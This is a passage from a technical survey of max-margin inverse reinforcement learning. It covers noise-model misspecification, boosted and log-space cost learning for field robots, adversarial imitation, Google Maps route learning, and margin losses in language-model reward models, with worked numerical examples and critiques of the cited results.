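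Tao and Cao (2020), in *Learn to Exceed*, object to the margin itself. They argue that max-margin methods assume the expert should always do better than the learner, which makes no sense if the aim is a learner that does better than the expert. This is true under the learned reward, where no policy can beat the expert if the expert meets every margin. But the learner can sometimes still beat the expert under the true reward. For the driver who lost five minutes, MMP left one margin unmet and found a faster route.

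Tao and Cao's alternative trains the reward and the policy together. It minimises λ times the learner's lead over the expert, minus the learner's total reward, with λ below 1. If both terms use the same learner trajectory and the same discounting, this is equivalent to maximising

(1 − λ) × (learner's reward) + λ × (expert's reward)

so the reward rises for what the expert did and also for whatever the learner happens to do. Nothing forces the expert to stay ahead any more. But unlike a ranking, the learner's own behaviour is no evidence about which improvements the expert would want.

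### Noise models can be wrong too

A noise model is an assumption about which errors are likely, and it can be wrong. On the ten trips with the twelve-minute blunder, maximum entropy IRL also gives the penalty per minute a weight of about −0.04, which would mean that the driver likes long routes. Its noise model treats a twelve-minute error as far rarer than a one-minute error, which may be true of someone comparing two routes but not of someone who is lost.

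Two reasonable noise models can also disagree about the same data. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths, where the first decision is between path 3 and a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. Maximum entropy IRL gives each path a probability of one third. The model with noise in each move gives path 3 one half and the others a quarter each, because it divides the probability equally at every fork. Suppose a driver with no preference chooses each path a third of the time. Fitting the second model to these trips makes paths 1 and 2 look better than path 3 by ln 2, or 0.69, because two thirds of the trips take the road that splits. If a driver with no preference follows the second model instead, maximum entropy IRL makes path 3 look better by 0.69.

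Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that an expert's errors and reward can't be learned together from behaviour without further assumptions. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, where the planner is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The corridor expert who always goes right could have the reward (0, 0, 1) and a planner that maximises it, the reward (0, 0, −1) and a planner that minimises it, or the zero reward and a planner that goes right whatever the reward is. All three pairs always produce the same behaviour.

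Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because these degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. The true account of a person's preferences and biases is likely to be more complicated. The learner therefore needs some assumption about people that doesn't come from watching them act, such as that they rarely choose the worst option on purpose. Rankings are one source of such information.

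In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward is still good enough when the assumed model of behaviour is somewhat wrong. A wrong discount factor is more serious than a wrong level of noise, which does little harm in the usual noise models. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, for instance, doubling the assumed confidence α halves the inferred rewards, which leaves every policy in the same order.

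Suppose an expert is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward two steps later. If the expert's discount factor is γ = 0.5, the later reward must be 4, but a learner who assumes γ = 0.9 infers only 1.23. If both rewards were available immediately and the larger one cost 2 to collect, the expert would take it for a net gain of 2, while the learner would turn it down. In a 2024 follow-up paper, Skalse and Abate measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, and find that small errors in the assumed model can have very large effects.

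These results concern the reward, but MMP is meant only to imitate the expert's routes. Someone who needs only that, on maps much like the training maps, can check its predictions against withheld trips without determining what the expert really wants.

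## Nonlinear rewards: from boosted cost maps on field robots to neural networks (2006 to 2026)

Most of the methods so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that someone chose in advance. This can be very restrictive. Suppose the only feature of a map square is its brightness in a satellite photo, with trees at 0.2, roads at 0.5 and rooftops at 0.8. With a linear cost function, the cost of a road square is the average of the costs of a tree square and a rooftop square, so it can't be lower than both, whatever the weight. An engineer could add a feature for mid-grey squares, but Ratliff and colleagues write that building a good enough set of features can be one of the hardest and slowest parts of designing a robot.

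A neural network could learn such features by itself. A common objection is that max-margin IRL relies on constrained optimisation, which works poorly with neural networks.

### Which obstacles the hinge loss removes

The objection combines several obstacles, and the most obvious is the number of constraints. Ordinary network training can't enforce billions of constraints, but the hinge loss replaces them with a single number to minimise. If a network with parameters θ computes the reward r_θ(s, a), the gradient of the hinge loss on one map is

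Σ over s, a of [n*(s, a) − n_E(s, a)] ∇r_θ(s, a)

where n* counts how often the route from loss-augmented planning takes action a in state s, and n_E counts how often the expert does. The planner supplies the counts, and backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, supplies the rest.

The maximum in the hinge loss creates kinks, which most modern networks also have. A rectified linear unit, for example, has a kink at zero because it outputs positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. At a kink in either the loss or the network, training uses the slope on one side.

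The hinge loss is convex in the rewards of the individual squares, but not in the parameters of a network that computes them, so MMP is no longer guaranteed to find the best weights. A log-likelihood loses its convexity in the same way, so this is a reason to be careful with networks rather than margins.

A network can also meet a fixed margin just by making its outputs larger. Linear MMP discourages this by penalizing the squared length of the weights, so making the rewards ten times larger makes the penalty 100 times larger. In a network with three layers of weights, rectified linear units and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight, so making the output ten times larger multiplies the penalty by only about 4.6. The hinge loss limits this growth because its gradient is zero once every margin holds, but the width of the margin relative to the size of the rewards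 then depends partly on the network's depth and on when training stops.

Training with the hinge loss still requires a new plan at every update, because the previous plan used the old rewards. In *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (2009), Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues consider this a severe limitation for problems with many dimensions. With 100 positions per dimension, a planner faces 10,000 states in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Maximum entropy IRL has an even harder problem to solve at each update, since it has to sum over all routes instead of finding the best one.

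### MMPBoost: one new feature at a time

The first nonlinear version of MMP came out in the same year as MMP itself. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, start with a few simple features and let the algorithm, MMPBoost, build more. It repeats five steps:

1. Train linear MMP with the current features.
2. Run loss-augmented planning on every map.
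3. Label the squares on the planned route +1, because their cost should rise, and the squares on the expert's route −1, because theirs should fall.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict these labels from the original features.
5. Apply the classifier to every square of every map, and add its output as a new feature.

In the brightness example, suppose the planned route crosses trees and rooftops while the expert follows a road. The labels are then +1 at brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and −1 at 0.5. A small decision tree can separate these labels with two thresholds, and its output is the missing road feature.

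The labels mark the direction in which the hinge loss falls fastest if every square has its own adjustable cost. Adjusting each square separately would only fit the training maps, so the classifier approximates the same change with a rule that also applies to new maps. Adding up simple rules in this way is called boosting.

Ratliff and colleagues tested MMPBoost using a grey overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant as features. With these features, linear MMP gave nearly every square the same high cost, so its planner went straight to the goal. MMPBoost imitated the demonstrated routes much better on a new area, and the first feature it built mostly detected roads. MMPBoost also beat linear MMP when linear MMP was given additional features that people had designed for this imagery. This second result is more impressive because the first comparison relied on blurred images,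 which were a particularly poor fit for a linear cost.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the FIRL method from the previous section, points out that step 4 has a weakness because MMPBoost's classifiers use only the expert's route and the current best route, while FIRL uses the whole state space. If neither route crosses any water, for example, the cost of water depends on how the classifier happens to generalize.

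A second test used 301 examples from a person driving a large robot by remote control over several kilometres of rough ground. MMPBoost received sensor data from within 10 metres of the robot and treated the next 10 metres of driving as the driver's intended route. After a few rounds of boosting, its routes were closer to the driver's than those of the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. MMPBoost started from that system's features, so it also benefited from the engineers' work.

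### Teaching a fast planner to guide a slow one

In the third application of MMPBoost, the expert was a footstep planner, a program that finds good places for a walking robot to put its feet. Such planners are often too slow to replan while the robot walks. Ratliff and colleagues trained a simple two-dimensional planner to reproduce the path that the robot's body took in the footstep planner's solutions. The footstep planner then used the simple planner's costs to estimate its distance from the goal, so it searched fewer dead ends.

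The table gives the average factor by which the learned estimate reduced the number of search steps, compared with two older estimates, the straight-line distance to the goal and an estimate from a hand-tuned cost map. Inflating an estimate, here by a factor of about 2.5, makes the search head more directly for the goal and is usual in practice. Best-first search uses only the estimate.

| Robot and search | Compared with straight-line distance | Compared with hand-tuned costs |
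|---|---|---|
| Two legs, no inflation | 123 | 20 |
| Two legs, inflated | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Two legs, best-first | 273 | 6.4 |
| Four legs, inflated | 2.2 | 3.5 |

A few very large ratios dominate some of these averages. The average of 123, for example, has a standard deviation of 271. The faster search also found somewhat worse plans in some settings. With inflation, its plans for the two-legged robot needed roughly ten more footsteps than those found with the straight-line estimate. This is still a good use of MMP, because a program can supply as many demonstrations as the learner needs. There is also no need to infer the program's true objective, since the learned costs only have to make the search faster.

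### LEARCH: costs that multiply

A* needs positive costs. MMPBoost ensures this by retraining linear MMP in every round, which makes it slow and complicated. LEARCH, the method that Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell present in *Learning to Search*, stores the logarithm of each cost instead. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the costs, subtract L, and run the planner on every map.
2. Mark the squares on the planned route +1 and those on the expert's route −1.
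3. Fit a function h of the features to these marks. It can be a linear function, a decision tree or a small neural network.
4. Multiply the cost of every square by exp(αh), where α is the step size.

Suppose all costs start at 1, h is −1 on road and 1 on grass, and α is 0.5. After one round, the cost is 0.61 on road and 1.65 on grass. If h stays the same for six rounds, the costs become 0.05 and 20, a ratio of about 400. If the method added αh instead, the cost on road would reach zero after two rounds.

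Ratliff and colleagues argue that such large ratios suit robot navigation, where some ground is far worse than the rest. They tested linear MMP and LEARCH with a linear h on the same features, which were smoothed versions of a grey image. Linear MMP still chose the shortest route after 300 iterations, while LEARCH imitated the expert well on new ground after six rounds. A large part of the benefit of a nonlinear reward can therefore come from the logarithm alone.

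The version with a linear h also deals with the problem of units that Neu and Szepesvári raised, because it in effect divides each step by the squared size of the features on the two routes. Recording a feature in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its gradient ten times larger and the squared size a hundred times larger. The step is then ten times smaller, but it multiplies a feature value ten times larger, so the change in cost stays the same.

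With the logarithm, the loss is no longer convex everywhere. Suppose the expert's route costs 1, the only alternative costs exp(w), and the alternative must cost at least 1 more than the expert's route. The hinge loss is 2 − exp(w) until it reaches zero at w = 0.69. Its slope is −1 at w = 0 but only −0.007 at w = −5. An ordinary gradient step would therefore barely change w when the alternative's cost is far too low, which is when the reward needs the largest correction. LEARCH avoids starting there by initially setting all costs to 1.

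Real demonstrations caused a different problem, because people often give an obstacle more room than any cost map can justify. If the expert crosses 12 squares of uniform grass where 10 would do, the marks add up to −2, so every round lowers the cost of grass. But no cost of grass would make the longer route the best one, and over time these reductions can undo what the learner has correctly inferred from other demonstrations. Ratliff and colleagues therefore divide the marks on each route by the route's length, so that the marks on uniform grass cancel. This change improved LEARCH's routes on validation maps.

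### Six hundred kilometres with Crusher

The largest field test of LEARCH used Crusher, a six-wheeled robot for rough terrain. Crusher planned long trips with a cost map made from satellite images and aerial laser scans. Engineers had previously written the formula for these costs by hand, which usually took several days for each site.

Ratliff and colleagues compared a learned map with the existing hand-tuned one for an area of about 60 square kilometres, or roughly 167 million squares at a resolution of 60 centimetres. A team member who hadn't worked on either map drew the validation routes. The average dissimilarity from these routes was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the hand-tuned one, on a scale where 0 means staying on the drawn route and values close to 1 mean staying far from it. This measure favours the learned map because LEARCH trains for it.

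The trials with the robot are more convincing. Crusher drove the same course with different maps, and the cost of the terrain it crossed was calculated from its own sensor data, which is much more detailed than the maps.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
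| Course 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Course 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but faster, and the total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. Two courses are a small sample, and these costs were calculated with another system that engineers had tuned. But LEARCH had not trained on that system's scores, so the lower costs don't come only from judging LEARCH on its own measure. LEARCH became the default source of Crusher's maps in 2007 and 2008, and the robot drove more than 600 kilometres with them in monitored tests.

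On Crusher, the best choice for h overall was a linear function with a handful of small decision trees, rather than a neural network. At this scale, overfitting was a bigger problem than optimisation. Nonlinear functions often did better on the training routes and worse on the validation routes. Ratliff and colleagues trained small networks, with 15 and 3 hidden units, for the footholds and grasps described earlier without apparent difficulty, but they show the results mainly in pictures.

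### Margins on single actions

A learner can avoid the planning problem by demanding a margin between single actions instead of whole routes. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, start from this loss:

J(q) = (1/N) Σ_i (max over a of [q(s_i, a) + l_i(a)] − q(s_i, a_i))

Here q(s, a) is a score for action a in state s, and a_i is the expert's action in state s_i. The required margin l_i(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. This is MMP's hinge loss with actions in place of routes, so finding the worst violator only requires comparing a few numbers.

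The drawback is that the learner no longer looks ahead, which was the weakness of the classifier in the 2006 laser experiment. Piot and colleagues address it with the fact that any set of scores implies a reward. If q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, then on a recorded move from s to s′ the reward must have been about

q(s, a) − γ max over a′ of q(s′, a′)

Their method, RCAL, adds a constant times the average absolute value of this implied reward to the loss, so training favors scores that require little reward. RCAL can also use anyone's recorded moves, including random ones.

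In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.5, suppose the expert demonstrations include a move right from cell 2, where the best score is now 1, but no moves from cell 1. The classification loss doesn't distinguish left from right in cell 1. If the data also include random moves in both directions from cell 1, the implied rewards for those moves are zero only when right scores 0.5 and left scores 0.25. With these scores, the learner correctly chooses right without running a planner. But the added term makes the loss non-convex, so training may end in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

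Piot and colleagues tested RCAL with boosted decision trees on a driving simulator and on 100 random decision problems. With only the expert's data, it did better than the same classifier without the added term. The two IRL methods did badly, mainly because the algorithm that turned their rewards into policies often failed with so little data. After the researchers added 100 short random trajectories to the driving data, one of the IRL methods, SCIRL, did about as well as RCAL, but SCIRL needed 3,645 hand-chosen features, whereas RCAL used 30 small trees. RCAL remained clearly ahead on the random problems, which suited its assumption that rewards are rare, since only a tenth of the states had any reward.

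*Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control* combines planning with the prediction of single actions. A planner on a road map can explain which roads a driver takes to the airport, and a classifier that looks at nearby obstacles can explain why the driver swerves around a parked van. Ratliff and colleagues add the two scores, and make the probability of an action fall exponentially with its total cost. There is no margin, and the loss isn't convex even if the costs are linear. But without the classifier's part, the loss is never below MMP's hinge loss with L removed, which is convex, and exceeds it by at most T ln n for a route of T steps with at most n actions at each. For 20 steps and three actions, the difference is at most 22.

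*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester et al., 2018) later applied the same action-level margin loss directly to a deep network that learns Atari games, with a margin of 0.8. The network learns the value of each action from the game's score, so it doesn't need to infer a reward. But demonstrations show only a few of the possible actions, and the network's values for the others could be anything. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest value it finds to update its other estimates, so it would spread these errors. The margin loss pushes the values of the actions the demonstrator didn't choose below the value of the chosen one. The trained network beat the best demonstration in 14 of 42 games. So a margin can work well in a deep network, at least when it applies to a few actions at a time and the true reward is available to correct it.

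### Classifiers and imitators

Much of the work on deep IRL used maximum entropy rather than a margin. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015) replaced the linear reward in maximum entropy IRL with a neural network. The gradient has the same form as the one for the hinge loss above, except that n* becomes the expected number of visits under the model's stochastic policy. Computing this expectation still requires summing over all routes in every update. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) made the approach practical for continuous movements by estimating the sum from sampled movements. It trains a policy alongside the reward to produce samples where the reward is high.

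Ho and Ermon (2016) went a step further in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). They begin with a general problem that covers many earlier methods. Apart from a bonus for randomness, the learner looks for the policy π that minimises

max over r in the allowed class of [V_r(expert) − V_r(π)]

where V_r is the value of a policy under reward r. If the class contains only linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, this is the problem that the 2004 algorithm solves. If the weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, it is Syed and Schapire's game.

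GAIL allows a much larger class of reward functions. A discriminator network estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert, and the learner's reward is −ln D(s, a). The discriminator can't meet a margin by inflating its output, because a probability never exceeds 1. Between discriminator updates, the learner only improves its policy a little, rather than solving a full planning problem.

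In a post on Arbital, Christiano describes the 2004 weights as a classifier and explains why it has to train against all of the learner's earlier policies, not just the latest. The three-policy example from the section on Abbeel and Ng illustrates this. The expert's features are (0.5, 0.5), and the available policies have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Against (1, 0) alone, the best weights point in the direction (−1, 1), and the planner returns the policy with features (0, 1). Against (0, 1) alone, they point in the direction (1, −1), and the planner returns to (1, 0). This cycle could continue forever, but Abbeel and Ng's method prevents it by comparing the expert with all earlier policies. Christiano suggests giving those policies equal weight and rewarding the classifier for being less predictable.

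In adversarial training, the discriminator usually sees only recent behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) notes that methods like GAIL can be unstable. Like the 2004 algorithm, GAIL produces a policy but leaves a reward that is of little use on a new map. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so its reward is the same for every action.

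### Margins in neural motion planners

Self-driving cars test the objection more directly, because some of their planners use large networks trained with a max-margin planning loss. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes one. The network takes laser scans and a detailed road map as input and produces a cost for every position the car could occupy over the next few seconds. The planner samples many physically possible trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. During training, the human driver's trajectory has to cost less than each sampled alternative by a margin. This margin grows with the alternative's distance from the human's trajectory, and is larger still if the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits something.

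Sampling makes the inner problem easy, since finding the worst violator only requires comparing the sampled trajectories. The loss can't correct a bad trajectory that never appears in the sample, but the planner can choose that trajectory only if it appears in a later sample.

Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the planner on recorded driving from several North American cities. A network that directly imitated the driver's path stayed closer to that path on average, but the planner with learned costs collided less often. This shows that a large network can learn useful costs from a max-margin loss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the margin because the comparison was between whole systems. Later planners from the same group, including P3 (2020) and MP3 (2021), also used a max-margin loss.

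### Google Maps: the margin against its rivals at scale

Barnes and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they trained several IRL methods with the same networks on the same data. They wanted to recommend routes that people would choose. Their road network has 200 million states, and the data include 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation.

They learned a reward rather than a policy so that Google could answer route requests quickly. It can compute the reward of each road segment once, store it, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route, which they consider too slow for many online services.

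Their own method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), assumes that drivers consider all routes for the next H steps, with some randomness, and then follow the best route to the destination. RHIP reduces to MMP at H = 0 if the margin counts as part of the reward, to Ramachandran and Amir's noise model at H = 1, and to maximum entropy IRL when H has no limit.

For example, a driver might reach a junction where road A leads to a single route of cost 2, and road B leads to a second junction with three routes of cost 3 each. With H = 0, the driver always takes A. With H = 1, only the best route after each road counts, so the probability of A is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻³), or 73%. With no limit on H, all three routes on B count, and the probability of A falls to 48%.

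MMP has an advantage at this scale because it needs only the best route, which a standard search algorithm finds quickly. It also avoids a failure that Barnes and colleagues observed in maximum entropy IRL, which sums over routes of every length, including routes with loops. If each extra step doubles the number of routes but adds less than ln 2 (about 0.69) to a route's cost, longer routes get more and more of the total probability, and the loss becomes infinite. Barnes and colleagues had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully to manage this.

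But MMP was less accurate. The table gives the percentage of driving trips in nine cities for which the predicted route exactly matched the real one. The network had two hidden layers of 18 units. The model with segment corrections learned a separate adjustment for every road segment, up to 360 million worldwide.

| Reward model | MMP | Noise in each move | Maximum entropy IRL | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
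| Linear | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Segment corrections | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Network and segment corrections | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The fastest route was correct for 40.3% of trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties, for instance for U-turns and unpaved roads, raised this to 42.7%. All the learned models started from this second baseline, so linear MMP ended up slightly worse than where it began.

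The deep-learning objection explains only part of MMP's deficit, because MMP was already 2.8 points behind maximum entropy IRL with linear rewards. Replacing the linear reward with a network made no difference to MMP, but adding a network to the segment corrections lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points, while the other methods gained about one point each. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the same addition left MMP almost unchanged and improved the others by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, replacing the linear reward with a network for these vehicles improved MMP by 0.9 points, more than it improved any other method. Networks and margins can therefore work together, but MMP benefited from networks less reliably than the other methods did.

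The segment corrections improved every method more than the network did, partly because they can repair mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the error.

Disagreement among drivers is a likely reason that MMP still did worse. Even the best method predicted only half of the trips exactly, so on many trips no single route may have had a majority. As the previous section explained, the hinge loss can then fail to favour the most common route, however much data it has. Barnes and colleagues similarly write that MMP lacks robustness to noise in real data and has lost favour to probabilistic methods.

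The choice of measure matters too. MMP trains for similarity to the demonstrated route, so it should do relatively well on average overlap with the real route. By that measure, MMP with segment corrections scored 0.707 on driving trips, nearly level with the best versions of the other methods (0.708 to 0.710). For two-wheelers it was still behind, at 0.746 against 0.752 to 0.759. Barnes and colleagues tried only three margin sizes (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and don't say how the margin depended on the route, so a better dissimilarity function might have narrowed the gap.

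RHIP beat its nearest rivals by only 0.2 points for both kinds of vehicle. With a horizon of ten steps, it was most accurate and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues used RHIP for the worldwide driving model, which took 1.4 GPU-years to train and raised the share of exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%. The trips came from people using Google's navigation, who often follow its suggested route, so the existing system had probably influenced the behaviour the new one learned from.

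## Margins in reward learning for language models (2023 to 2026)

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred reply higher, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. Several losses used to train these reward models contain a margin, and some researchers use max-margin IRL to infer what a trained model was rewarded for.

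### One prompt, two replies

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process without a reward. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to produce the next state. A planner would have to search an enormous number of possible texts. Most reward learning avoids this search by treating a whole reply as one action, so the prompt is the only state and the process ends after one step.

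The margin constraint shrinks to a comparison of two numbers,

R(preferred) ≥ R(rejected) + M

and the hinge loss to max(0, M − Δ), where Δ is the preferred reply's lead. The data already contain the rival, so no planning problem remains. The majority problem from the taxi routes also disappears within a single pair, because one of two replies always has at least half of the votes.

The drawback is that computing the loss no longer involves finding the worst violator, so the loss doesn't limit the scores of replies outside the sample. RLHF then trains the language model to find replies with high scores.

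### Recovering the reward of a detoxified model

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether max-margin IRL can recover a known reward. They trained two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (70 and 410 million parameters), to be less toxic using RLHF with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then treated the trained model as the expert. The learned reward was linear in the language model's internal representation of the text, and it had to score the expert's non-toxic replies above toxic replies from the model before RLHF.

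The dataset contained 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with 500 held out for testing. The recovered reward classified 84.15% of comments correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. According to an appendix, however, the smaller model's reward recognised 99.2% of the harmless test comments but only 50% of the toxic ones, which on a balanced test set comes to about 75% accuracy, not 84%.

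Accuracy is also an odd measure of recovery. Both recovered rewards predicted the labels slightly more accurately than the original classifier did, so they must differ from the reward that the method was meant to find. Because the method sorts its examples into toxic and non-toxic, the recovered rewards may partly reflect that sorting rather than the model's behaviour.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards for a new round of RLHF. The table gives the estimated probability of a toxic reply on a standard set of prompts.

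| Model | Before RLHF | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the original, though neither had much effect on the larger model. When the original RLHF run had hardly changed the replies, the recovered reward for the smaller model was no better than chance, and training on it raised toxicity to 16.5%. This is expected because the expert and its rival then produce similar replies.

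Training ran for 60 epochs and produced a slightly different reward after each. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards had similarly high scores, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. All eight came from one training run on a model that had learned from one known reward, so their differences reflect how loosely the data constrain the reward and can't show how people's preferences differ. Joselowitz and colleagues nevertheless regard this non-identifiability as a strength, since the different rewards might reflect different human preferences and a user could choose among them.

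### Failure-aware IRL

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on pairs that the current reward handles badly. They identify these pairs in two ways. The first method flags every pair whose lead Δ is below a threshold, which includes both wrong rankings and near ties. The threshold changes during training so that obvious errors are flagged first and subtler ones later. The second method requires toxicity labels and flags a pair if the reward has the wrong sign for either reply.

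The reward is the sum of two parts, one trained on all pairs and one only on failures. In the margin variant, failures have to meet a larger margin than other pairs. The entropy variant uses the loss

−ln σ(Δ/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

and gives failures a lower temperature τ or a larger weight. With two replies, maximum entropy IRL is the same as the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that T-REX used to compare trajectories.

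Patel and colleagues collected 20,000 pairs of replies for each of four model families with 135 to 410 million parameters. Each pair had one reply from before RLHF and one from after, and they always counted the later reply as preferred. The baselines were ordinary max-margin IRL, with a margin of 0.8, and maximum entropy IRL, with a temperature of 1. The table gives the results for Pythia-410M. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward separates good replies from bad ones. STARC measures the distance from the true reward after removing differences in scale and shift, so lower is better.

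| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin variant, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Entropy variant, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Margin variant, failures from low leads | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Entropy variant, failures from low leads | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

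In Patel and colleagues' table, both variants that rely on low leads classify better than their baselines but are further from the true reward. This contradicts their statement that the variant which finds its own failures has the lowest STARC error. Only the variants with labels come closer to the true reward, and those labels give them extra information about the answer. The two baselines perform nearly equally, so the margin has no clear disadvantage against maximum entropy in this setting.

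The recovered rewards were still useful. In a new round of RLHF on another of the models, a failure-aware reward reduced the toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard IRL reward and 4% for the true reward.

However, a near tie isn't always a failure. If both replies are harmless, there may be no difference to learn, yet the method requires its largest margin between these two equally good replies. When Patel and colleagues reduced the share of pairs in which a toxic reply had become harmless, every method got worse, and with very few such pairs the failure-aware method could do worse than the baselines.

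### When a margin can be rescaled

Both papers state the classical constraint with a margin of 1 and describe the 1 as arbitrary because it can be rescaled together with the weights. As with L in MMP, only the overall size of the margins is arbitrary, not their ratios.

Suppose the preferred reply is one unit more polite in one pair and one unit more accurate in another. The smallest weights that meet a margin of 1 in both pairs are (1, 1), and raising both margins to 10 changes them to (10, 10). If the margin is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, the weights are (1, 2), so accuracy counts twice as much as politeness.

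Rescaling also weakens the main theorem in *Learning from Failures*. Patel and colleagues prove that a larger margin on failures shrinks the set of acceptable weights, and conclude that the reward becomes less ambiguous. But any weights that meet the ordinary margin M everywhere will also meet the larger margin M_fail everywhere if they are multiplied by M_fail/M. The larger margin therefore excludes only weight vectors that are too short, and every ranking of replies that was possible before is still possible. Emphasising failures can still change which reward the training produces, as the table shows.

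Size does matter once a reward is used to train a language model. RLHF penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a strength β. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) gives the best possible result of this training as

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model, x the prompt and y the reply. Suppose two replies were equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. If all rewards are tripled, it becomes 20 times as likely. A route planner would return the same route in both cases, but here the person running the training has to adjust β along with the reward.

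### Margins from human ratings

The reward model for Meta's Llama 2 had a margin that depended on how much better one reply was. Human raters chose the better reply and also said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or that they were unsure). *Llama 2* (2023) gives the loss as

−ln σ(Δ − m)

where m is a number assigned to the rating. For a lead of 1, a margin of 3 makes the update about three times as strong as it would be without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap for longer.

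This is the log-likelihood with a margin from the comparison of MMP with maximum entropy IRL, and it approaches MMP's hinge loss at low temperatures. Write r_A for the preferred reply's score and r_B for the other's, let the dissimilarity of the rejected reply be m, and set the temperature to 1. The general function c_T becomes

ln[exp(r_A) + exp(r_B + m)] − r_A = −ln σ(r_A − r_B − m)

The resemblance is only in the formula, since *Llama 2* adds the margin to an existing ranking loss and does not derive it from IRL. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) traces its margin to support vector machines, boosting and face recognition, and *APLOT* (2025) points to a loss for learning similarities between examples. Joselowitz and colleagues credit their loss to the 2006 paper on MMP, and Patel and colleagues cite Ng and Russell as well as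 Abbeel and Ng. But neither of these two methods has a margin that grows with the difference between replies, so they are less like MMP than the losses with no declared link to IRL.

Meta's researchers tried two sets of margins for the helpfulness reward model. The last three columns give the percentage of test pairs that the model ranked correctly.

| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | No margin | With small margins | With large margins |
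|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The gain was half a point overall and at most 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and larger margins pushed them further. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

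A short calculation suggests why this happens. Suppose nine in ten raters prefer reply A, and every rater calls their choice significantly better. Without a margin, the score difference that best fits these ratings is ln 9, or about 2.2, which correctly corresponds to a 90% preference for A under the Bradley–Terry model. With a margin of 3, the best fit is 5.1, which corresponds to 99.4% under the same model, so the score difference no longer matches how often raters agree.

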